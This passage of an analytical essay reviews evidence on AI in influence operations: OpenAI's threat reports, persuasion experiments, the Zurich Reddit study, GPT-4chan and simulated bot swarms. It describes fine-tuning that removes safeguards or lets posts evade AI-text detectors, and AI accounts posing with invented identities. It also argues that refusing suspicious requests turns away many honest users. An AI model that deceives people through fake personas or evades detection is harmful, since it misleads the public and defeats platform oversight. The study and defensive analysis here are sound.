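With misinformation, the danger usually depends on whether the text is true, who will appear to have written it and where it will be shared, and the model often has no access to this information. A request for bomb-making instructions, by contrast, is dangerous because of what it asks for.

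Requests that could serve a disinformation campaign can also be legitimate. News agencies ask every day for articles about Ukraine to be translated from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. Press officers, barristers and students preparing for debates rewrite reports to favour one side, and novelists and advertising copywriters need comments in the voices of five different people. A model may be unable to recognise even a false factual claim if it concerns last week's events, which the model hasn't learned about.

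A company could refuse anything that looks suspicious, but the numbers are against it. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests for social media posts comes from an influence operation. A very good filter catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The chance that a flagged request really comes from an operation is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009$$

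or under 1 per cent. The company would turn away about 110 honest requests for every one from an operator. The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever operators are rare and their requests look ordinary. It may also explain why developers have trained models to refuse misinformation less firmly than help with weapons, where a wrongly refused customer is a smaller loss.

Tests of refusals probably overstate how well guardrails work. Researchers need requests that are clearly wrong, so they ask for claims such as vaccines causing autism. A real operator can often leave out the part that a model would recognise as wrong.

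A company can judge a user's intent better from a whole account than from a single request. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its investigators focus on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes users who wrote prompts in Chinese, asking for posts that attacked data centres in the United States in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. A novelist in Shanghai could make one such request, but a long series of them, matching posts that later appear on several social networks, is hard to explain innocently.

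### What operators do with ordinary ChatGPT

OpenAI's threat reports from 2026 describe real operations that used the normal ChatGPT with its guardrails in place. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest refusal. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The plan included complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents.

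At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, though the refusal may have made the work slower or worse. The user had also described the purpose openly, which made the request much easier to refuse than most.

Other operators described in the same report got a good deal of ordinary help from ChatGPT. A group defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina used it to write news articles in Argentinian Spanish, and then comments replying to them. A user probably based in Russia used it to write long articles for African news websites. Many of these articles appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists.

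Some operations needed little generated text. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. ChatGPT wrote the posts that advertised the institute, but not the articles on its website. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America. The operators ran a fake research centre and used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published research was the work of local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked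 documents, which a stricter guardrail might have stopped.

OpenAI could read the prompts, match generated text to posts online, ban the accounts and pass information to other companies and the authorities. The banned operators lost a useful tool but kept their websites, social media accounts and staff. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but Russian operators got around this by hiding their location.

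### What reach OpenAI found

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. An operation reaches Category 4 when mainstream media carry its material.

| Operation | Reach that OpenAI reported | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of the alleged cult leader | Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions; some regional news sites carried articles | Low 4 |
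| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | Little on social media; several news sites carried articles | Low 4 |
| Content for Rybar, a Russian network | Wide spread across social media, but no pick-up by mainstream news | High 3 |
| International Burke Institute | Few views for most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel | Low 3 |
| Fake research centre in Latin America | The highest rating of any operation OpenAI has disrupted | 5 |

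The Rybar case comes close to a natural experiment. One prompt produced seven tweets, and six accounts on X each posted one. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, the most of the six, while an account with 827 followers got 57, the fewest. The tweets weren't identical, so the wording could have played some part, but audience size is a much better explanation for a difference this large.

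The campaign against Takaichi did badly. The most popular of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views. The Chinese user's reports mentioned more than 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 per cent) got over 300 shares or comments. An official reporting to superiors would have little reason to understate the response, though OpenAI couldn't confirm the figures.

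The Latin American operation is an exception to the general finding of low reach. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that it was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, and that an Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles under false names. But in most cases OpenAI didn't see the Russian operators using its models to create campaign material. Their success is better evidence for the value of a convincing organisation with real employees than for that of generated text.

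Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a much more effective campaign, in which AI agents spread fears about heart medication on social media. They report that it reached over 85,000 people in seven days and that 347 users repeated its claims. They don't make clear whether they ran the campaign among real users or simulated it, or how they measured the results, so their account is weak evidence against OpenAI's findings.

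### Operators that no provider sees

OpenAI can report only on operators who use its service and get caught. Careful operators have good reason not to type covert plans into an American company's chatbot, so the published cases may overrepresent careless ones, whose campaigns also do badly. On the other hand, OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and probably prefers striking ones. It also has an interest in showing that it catches offenders before they do much harm.

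The same selection effect makes it hard to judge how much guardrails matter in practice. Operators who knew that ChatGPT would refuse what they needed would have used something else from the start. The threat reports would then mostly cover operators who didn't need guardrails removed, whatever their true share of all operators.

In the Chinese case, the user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operation's own computers, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI learned of this only because someone used ChatGPT to edit the reports. CopyCop, which runs its own modified models, can write its articles without any provider seeing a prompt.

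## Fine-tuning models to persuade and to sound human

Unmodified models already write much of the misinformation an influence operator could want, so removing refusals may not be the most useful thing fine-tuning can do. Fine-tuning can also make a model argue more persuasively or write more like an ordinary person. In one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, a training method designed for persuasion made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. In another experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4o on real tweets cut a commercial AI-text detector's accuracy from 94.5 to 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing. It is less clear how much either change would help a real campaign, because people online can ignore arguments that paid participants in an experiment have to read.

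### How far one conversation moves opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom through a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues and told each model to persuade participants to adopt a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two turns and still be paid.

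Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final ratings of the two groups.

A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.94 points more than a 200-word message GPT-4o had written, an advantage of 41 per cent. This implies that the message moved opinion by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41) and the conversation by about 10. On average, someone who would otherwise have rated a statement at 50 would rate it at 60 after the conversation. A person can move ten points without changing sides, so the model didn't necessarily win over one person in ten. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

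### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of training for persuasion. In the first, they used ordinary fine-tuning to make a model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-4o into a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The model in the conversation drafted several replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

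| What changed | Effect on opinion | Accuracy of the models' claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining | +1.6 points | Higher, among open models with the same later training |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | +2.3 points | 62% accurate for the newer GPT-4o, against 78% with other instructions |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 points | – |
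| Open models fine-tuned to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | Up 4.9 points |
| Open models with replies picked by the reward model | +2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Closed models with replies picked by the reward model | +0.6 points | – |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |

The eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 moved opinion by about 9 points instead of 6 when the reward model picked its replies. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, moved it by 8.6. So a model small enough to run on a laptop could match a leading commercial one, though the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was already well ahead at 11.8.

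Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems outside the reach of developers' safeguards. This is plausible, but their small model relied on a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with people who reported their opinions. An operator would need an open-weight substitute and similar data, and strangers on social media don't report how much a reply changed their opinions. Once somebody had built such a reward model, however, others could reuse it.

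Simpler methods also leave less for fine-tuning to add. Prompting a model to use facts and evidence worked about as well as the reward model and required no training. Fine-tuning a model to imitate persuasive conversations, the method most people would try first, made it almost no more persuasive. Personalisation, a common fear about AI propaganda, never added more than one point.

### The cost in accuracy

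The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the models in the conversations were most persuasive when they made many claims, and they then tended to get more of them wrong. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. It made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent, or six or seven claims, were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent, or about one claim, were inaccurate.

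The inaccurate claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Belief rose by 11.9 points when GPT-4o argued for the theory, and by 4.6 points when the researchers also told it to use only accurate arguments. Part of the difference came from conversations in which GPT-4o declined to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory under the accuracy instruction, its effect was only 64 per cent as large as without the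 instruction.

So sticking to accurate claims seems to weaken propaganda more when its message is false. Most political issues have good true arguments on both sides, whereas a model arguing that the moon landings were fake soon runs out of them. It can still mislead people by choosing true facts carefully, which probably explains why some of the effect remained.

Costello and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. It raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points, not significantly more than the standard model's 11.9, and both versions tried to persuade in 97 per cent of conversations. Removing the guardrails therefore added little. GPT-5.2, by contrast, tried to promote the theory in only 21 per cent of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three recent models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by between 16 and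 23 points with their normal safeguards in place.

An immediate correction reversed these gains in belief, leaving participants who had talked to either version of GPT-4o believing the theory less than they had at the start. But people who see a false claim online rarely get a correction straight afterwards.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Participants in these experiments knew they were in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author whose view has shifted can award the reply a "delta". The team's short summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives these results:

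| Who wrote the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Unmodified models that also had guesses about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on earlier replies that had won a delta | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The fine-tuned model's replies did worst of the three groups, which fits the finding that imitating persuasive conversations adds little. But the other two groups of replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the difference may reflect the choice of models rather than the fine-tuning.

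The comparison with human users favours the AI, because another model had picked each AI reply as the best of 16 drafts, whereas the human figure includes everyone who replied, even carelessly. A fairer comparison is with experienced users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The fine-tuned model did better than about 75 per cent of them, and the personalised replies did better than 98 per cent.

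The team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded more than half because they later disappeared, leaving 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, about 70 of the 478 replies won a delta. If no reply to a missing post had won one, the overall rate would be about 7 per cent (70 of 1,061). The AI replies would still beat the human average, but by much less than the three to six times reported in the summary.

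The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in late April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers had not asked users for consent, and they admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The forum is meant for debate between people, and Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would stop trusting that they were debating with people.

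A spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that an ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project the year before. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit then issued "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised a stricter review process that would involve online communities beforehand, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

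Without a full paper or data, nobody outside the team can check how the researchers handled the missing posts or matched the human comparison. The team also wrote its summary while the experiment was still running. The results are good enough evidence that AI accounts can win arguments on a real forum for months, since the moderators confirmed that the accounts existed and deltas are public. They aren't enough to show precisely how much more persuasive the AI was than people, or to conclude firmly that fine-tuning made it less persuasive.

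The invented identities may also have helped earn the deltas. A reply that begins with the writer's own experience of assault carries more weight than an argument from a stranger who claims no such experience, and a model can invent that experience without fine-tuning.

### Whether detectors can recognise fine-tuned models

The Zurich team reported that no forum user ever suggested its comments came from AI. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) measured how much fine-tuning helps AI-written posts pass as human. The three researchers, from Canada's National Research Council, generated 505,159 posts on 11 contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They used four models, each before and after fine-tuning on unrelated real tweets. The fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26. People wrote half the posts in each detector test, so guessing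 would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Detector | GPT-4o, before → after fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% → 71.6% | 99.2% → 80.3% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% → 49.4% | 91.2% → 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% → 53.9% | not tested |

Before fine-tuning, the models wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis. Fine-tuning removed most such differences. The classifier is also a best case for the defender, because a platform would rarely have labelled posts from an operator's private model to train on. Training on posts from a closely related model instead made the classifier less accurate, with accuracy falling from 86.4 to 78.2 per cent for one version of the smallest Llama.

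*DACTYL* (2025) points out that two standard tests of detectors, MAGE and RAID, leave out text from fine-tuned models. Published figures may therefore overstate how well detectors work against influence operations.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tried to make nine open-weight models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. They concluded that the results remained clearly distinguishable from human writing, especially in emotional tone. But their classifier was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, close to what Dawkins and colleagues found with a classifier trained on the same model. The two teams mostly differ in emphasis. Both found a detectable difference, but Dawkins and colleagues stress that a defender without the operator's model can't find it.

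Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning helps a model's text evade detection. In Pagan and colleagues' tests, showing a model examples of a user's writing reliably made its text harder to detect, but adding fine-tuning sometimes made it easier. Fine-tuning helped most with models already trained to follow instructions, the kind Dawkins and colleagues used.

Judging many posts together could recover some of the lost accuracy. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, found that text designed to evade detection could pass as human in a single sample but became distinguishable again as the number of samples grew. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a detector is right about each post with a probability of 0.716, the figure for fine-tuned GPT-4o, and judges an account by a majority vote over 21 posts. If its errors are independent,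 it is right about the account with a probability of

$$\sum_{k=11}^{21}\binom{21}{k}\,0.716^{k}\,0.284^{21-k}\approx 0.98$$

In practice the gain would be smaller, because a detector that misclassifies one post by an account is likely to misclassify others in the same style. Voting also improves accuracy only if the detector does better than chance on single posts, so it wouldn't help GPTZero here.

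Platforms therefore need detectors that work at least weakly on text from models the detectors have never seen. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on text from models imitating real Reddit and Telegram users. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a random AI post as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detectors scored about 0.97 on new text of the same kind and 0.72 on posts by real Twitter bots, where existing detectors scored at most 0.62. The improvement is useful, but the models that produced the training text were given instructions and examples rather than fine-tuned, so the detectors may do worse against a fine-tuned model. Platforms can also look for accounts that act together, which doesn't depend on how any one post reads.

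### Persuasion outside the laboratory

People online scroll past messages that paid participants would read to the end. The best evidence that this matters comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally, and it continued for eight weeks. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

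The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the stealth effect would amount to about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of the open conversation would amount to about 21 points.

The chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. It raised the policy in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. But the lack of chances doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many were no more persuaded than others. A few sentences in a conversation about something else probably do much less than a sustained argument.

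Timing also explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the stealth effect had weeks to fade. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is still four times the stealth effect.

The study by Velez and colleagues was close to a field test of the slanted assistant that Pelrine and colleagues made from GPT-4, and the result is fairly reassuring. Participants also rated the stealth chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues relied on instructions and note that training the chatbot to persuade might have worked better. But if training raised the effect by half, as the reward model did for the small Llama, the effect would increase only from 0.034 to about 0.05.

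Fake accounts, by contrast, don't have to wait for a chance to persuade someone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. The AI's human opponents in that study included four world champions of competitive debating, so a person who argues with such an account may face a very capable persuader. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) provides evidence that AI can influence people's actions as well as their opinions. The Reddit experiment shows that some unpaid people will engage with an AI's arguments, although they had come to that forum to have their views challenged.

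Persuading someone of a claim doesn't necessarily lead them to spread it. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they were to share it. Models that raised belief in the theory had little effect on people's willingness to share posts supporting it, while models that argued against the theory made people much less willing.

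A campaign's average effect on its audience is the share of people who get into a conversation multiplied by the average effect on each of them. If 1 per cent of the audience does so and moves 10 points, the average shift is 0.1 points. Persuasion training that raised the 10 points to 15 would bring the average shift to 0.15 points, and so would getting 1.5 per cent of the audience to talk. Finding those extra people is probably the more pressing problem for most operators.

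Sounding human may help an operator more than arguing better. Orchinik and Rand (2026) found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that short warnings about AI cut its persuasive effect by about 48 per cent. A platform can attach such a warning to a chatbot, but not to an account it believes is run by a person.

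## Simulated networks of misinformation bots

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion concerns one model talking to one person. A network of bots might instead persuade people by making a claim look popular. Researchers have studied such networks almost entirely in simulations, which show more about what bots can do than about how people would react. An early exception is GPT-4chan, whose bots posted on a public forum in 2022.

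### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model without safety training, on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. The board is anonymous and notorious for racism and misogyny. Ten bots running the fine-tuned model posted there 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, making up about 10 per cent of the board's posts, according to Fortune (2022).

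GPT-J had no guardrails to remove. Fine-tuning taught it to write like the board's users, convincingly enough to confuse them. Some suspected a government agent or a whole team, and others dismissed the idea of a bot because the replies didn't read like a bot's. According to The Gradient (2022), the main giveaway was how often the bots posted. Together, the ten bots made 15,000 posts a day, so each posted about once a minute, day and night. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) recounts that after users worked this out, Kilcher adjusted the bots and sent them back.

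4chan was an unusually easy target. Its users post without accounts, so the bots didn't need believable posting histories, and hateful or incoherent posts attract little notice there. Kilcher argued that login requirements would stop his method from working on most websites, and even 4chan blocked him.

Kilcher called the project a prank that did little harm, but by early July, 360 people, mostly from universities and technology companies, had signed a statement condemning it. Nobody measured whether the posts changed anyone's views. Kilcher had published the model, and people downloaded it more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face, the hosting site, disabled access.

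### A chatroom of anti-vaccine bots

A closed simulation avoids exposing the public to the bots. *LLM Echo Chamber* (Ma, 2024) describes a chatroom in which several bots, with names such as Mr Hippo and Dr Owl, discuss vaccines with a human user. Ma, a master's student at Imperial College London, ran the bots on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with only 2.7 billion weights.

Ma first gave four models 520 harmful requests, then fine-tuned three of them to obey every instruction, much as Qi, Zeng and colleagues had done.

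| Model | Harmful requests answered before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9 of 520 | 422 of 520 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 8 of 520 | 383 of 520 |
| Gemma 7B | 454 of 520 | not tested |
| Phi-2 | 482 of 520 | 516 of 520 |

Phi-2 answered 93 per cent of the requests even before fine-tuning, which was one reason Ma chose it. The chatroom is therefore poor evidence that removing guardrails makes misinformation bots possible. Ma didn't try the chatroom with the original Phi-2, which might have worked nearly as well. The hostility to vaccines came from written instructions, not from the fine-tuning.

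In a sample conversation, the bots begin by calling vaccines harmful and agreeing with one another. When the user says that he is from Imperial College and thinks vaccines are good, one bot calls him a liar and the college corrupt. Other replies are much weaker. One bot describes vaccinating a patient with an allergy who recovered well, which doesn't support the case against vaccines. Another can't name the US president but adds that vaccines are a scam.

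Ma had GPT-4 score 16 conversations from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and persuasiveness. They averaged 4.21 for harmfulness, compared with 1 for an ordinary chat about cats, and 3.24 for persuasiveness, compared with 3 for the chat about cats.

The scores don't support Ma's description of the misinformation as extremely persuasive. The comparison is based on a single chat about cats, and a gap of 0.24 could easily be noise. Under the scoring guide, agreement among the participants also counted as a sign of persuasiveness, and Ma had designed the bots to agree.

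More importantly, GPT-4 scored the text, and its scores may not predict what people would believe after reading it. People tried the chatroom and gave feedback, but Ma reports no measurements of their beliefs. A better test would randomly assign people to a group of bots, a single bot or a neutral chat, and compare their views afterwards. The British experiments on AI persuasion did something similar with single models.

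Ma's project shows that one student could build a group of bots that stick to a false message and respond to what a user says, but not that the bots persuade anyone or that several are more persuasive than one.

### Personas that stay in character

Phi-2 is very small, and larger models that still run on a good home computer are better at adopting a persona. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested three open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion weights, along with Gemini Nano, a small Google model built into the Chrome browser. Olejnik used instructions rather than fine-tuning to give each model eight personas, from an encouraging moderate to a sarcastic far-right partisan.

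The personas responded to 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, the forum used in the Zurich experiment. In each discussion, they replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. This produced 11,520 replies and no refusals. The personas were expressing political opinions, though, so the models might still refuse to invent facts.

One of the four models, Qwen3-30B, scored how well each reply fitted its persona. The typical score was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. Using a tested model as the judge could bias the scores in its favour, but Qwen3-30B gave its own replies the lowest average score. A bigger weakness is that Olejnik didn't check any of the scores against human judgement.

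Olejnik found that the choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. He measured the effect of the model with

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the models' averages}}{\text{total variation}}$$

which was at most 0.051 for fit to the persona and to its ideology, so the choice of model explained about 5 per cent of the variation or less. When arguing with a comment, the sarcastic far-right persona scored 4.5 or 4.6 for ideology with every model, on a scale that ends at 4.6. A condescending moderate scored between 3.4 and 3.6.

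The choice of model mattered less than the choice of persona partly because Olejnik chose very different personas and fairly similar models. Including a model as weak as Phi-2 would probably have made the choice of model matter more. Still, an operator who loses access to one of these models can switch to another without losing much.

The far-left and far-right personas also became more extreme when they had to argue. Depending on the model, 42 to 64 per cent of their replies to original posts counted as extreme, compared with 69 to 85 per cent of their replies to opposing comments.

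But Olejnik tested single short replies, so the results show that a persona stays in character across many subjects, but not whether it would do so over weeks of conversation. The models also followed some instructions badly. At most a quarter of their replies to original posts were within 20 per cent of the requested length.

### IO Factory

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole campaigns instead of single replies. Its social network has 10,000 "civilians", language-model agents standing in for the public, and 1,000 operator accounts that push a message. A manager agent, invisible to the civilians, tracks the campaign and advises the operators. The campaign has ten phases, including studying the audience, producing content, amplifying it and adapting to the results.

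The researchers compared 13 runs with 13 matched runs that had no operators or manager. The campaigns raised civilians' trust in Russia and their support for eating insects by 0.13 points each on a scale from 0 to 10. In a separate set of 13 pairs, a campaign against public institutions lowered trust in them by 0.34 points. All three effects were statistically significant.

These numbers depend heavily on a rule that the researchers wrote. When a civilian sees a post, another model judges its content, and the program changes the civilian's belief by

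$$\Delta = p\,\tau\,u\,r\,\lambda\,d\,\gamma$$

Here $p$ is the judge's rating of how persuasive the post is, $\tau$ is the civilian's trust in its source, and $u$ is how readily that civilian changes their mind. The weight $r$ falls when the civilian sees the same post again, $d$ is the direction of the change, and $\gamma$ is the judge's confidence. The researchers set $\lambda$ in advance for each belief. Doubling it would double the effect of every post, and so roughly double the campaign's result, even if the bots wrote the same posts. Olejnik and colleagues therefore say that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

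The number of operators was also high, at one for every ten civilians, and about half the civilians interacted with an operator in some way. At that ratio, an operation on a platform with 10 million users would need a million fake accounts. The researchers also ran a simulation with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, but only to show that the system could handle that many agents.

IO Factory is more useful for tracing how a campaign might work. It records separately whether an operator wrote a post, whether a civilian saw it and whether it changed a belief. For example, the campaigns about Russia and insects shifted beliefs equally, but civilians ended up posting about Russia roughly three times as often. If real campaigns behave similarly, how often people discuss a subject would be a poor measure of a campaign's effect on their beliefs.

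Other simulations have produced quite different numbers. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), adding 80 opposing agents raised the share of participants against abortion by 12.5 per cent and the share against capitalism by 33.2 per cent. As in IO Factory, the participants were language models, and nobody knows how closely their changes of mind resemble people's.

### The case for worrying about swarms

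Schroeder and colleagues warned about malicious swarms in a June 2025 preprint, later published in *Science* in 2026. They define a swarm by five features: lasting identities, shared goals, quick adaptation, little human oversight and the ability to work across platforms. They think the greatest danger comes from combining these features, which could let one operator run thousands of accounts that appear to be unconnected people.

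People often judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it. This is sensible when the others have made up their own minds, but a swarm could fake that independence, and could persuade readers this way even if none of its comments contained a good argument. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each independent supporting comment should multiply the odds by 1.2. Ten such comments raise the odds to $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2 to 1, which is a probability of 86 per cent. If one operator wrote all ten, they should together count as one comment, which would raise the probability only to 55 per cent.

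Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass journalists and politicians, and to fill the web with text that later models will learn from. They present these harms as possibilities that depend on platforms' design and incentives.

Agents may be able to coordinate without much direction. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put ten campaigning agents among 40 ordinary ones on a simulated network. Telling the campaigners who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as having them regularly discuss and vote on strategy. However, the simulation was small, and the ordinary users were also language models.

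Fully autonomous swarms are still mostly experimental, as *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* points out. This review of the risks in Africa divides AI campaigns into four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted content | Writes or translates material for people to use | Operators who used ChatGPT to write articles |
| Coordinated personas | Gives accounts different identities and a shared message, under human direction | Ma's chatroom, in simulation |
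| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | IO Factory, in simulation |
| Goal-revising swarm | Changes its own intermediate goals and redistributes tasks | None; the review treats this level as speculative |

According to the review, combinations of people and AI are likely to come first. People can supply established accounts, local knowledge and credibility, while models supply volume and variety. This fits the Russian operation in Latin America that employed real researchers. Schroeder and Olejnik co-wrote the review, so it is better read as a qualification of their own warnings than as a reply from outside critics.

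### Looking for coordination

Olejnik argues that restricting access to models won't be enough, because small models that anyone can download already produce misinformation. Like Schroeder and colleagues, he wants defenders to look for accounts that act together. This approach also spares platforms from deciding which political claims are true.

Detectors usually look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, such as those that post the same text, share the same links or act at the same moments. Platforms can remove even very large networks if the networks are crude. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X and found that X had suspended 96.8 per cent of them, including every account that mainly posted political claims. But most of this activity was commercial, and the researchers could count only the coordination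 they detected.

AI-written campaigns are harder to detect. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel–Gaza and Israel–Iran conflicts. They then added AI-written campaigns, so they knew which messages a detector should find. Detectors that relied on identical text, shared links or timing failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out over time or left out the links.

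A detector that compared meaning did better. It found loud campaigns, even when they used several languages, but missed quiet ones. It also raised more false alarms for some political perspectives than for others, so a platform that relied on it could penalise one side's genuine supporters.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested the detectors in a simulated copy of the Telegram channels, and every detector failed. The simulated channels' messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so a campaign of similar messages didn't stand out. This is a problem for Schroeder and colleagues' proposal to test detectors against simulated swarms. The same problem may affect IO Factory, since language models write its civilians' posts.

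Olejnik suggests that AI personas may be suspiciously consistent, which would be another signal for detecting them. This is plausible, but he didn't build a detector or measure how consistent real people are. Committed activists also repeat the same views in the same tone for years, and an operator could tell a persona to be less consistent. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts already adjust their posting times and imitate the language of real communities, and proposes looking for changes in an account's behaviour instead.

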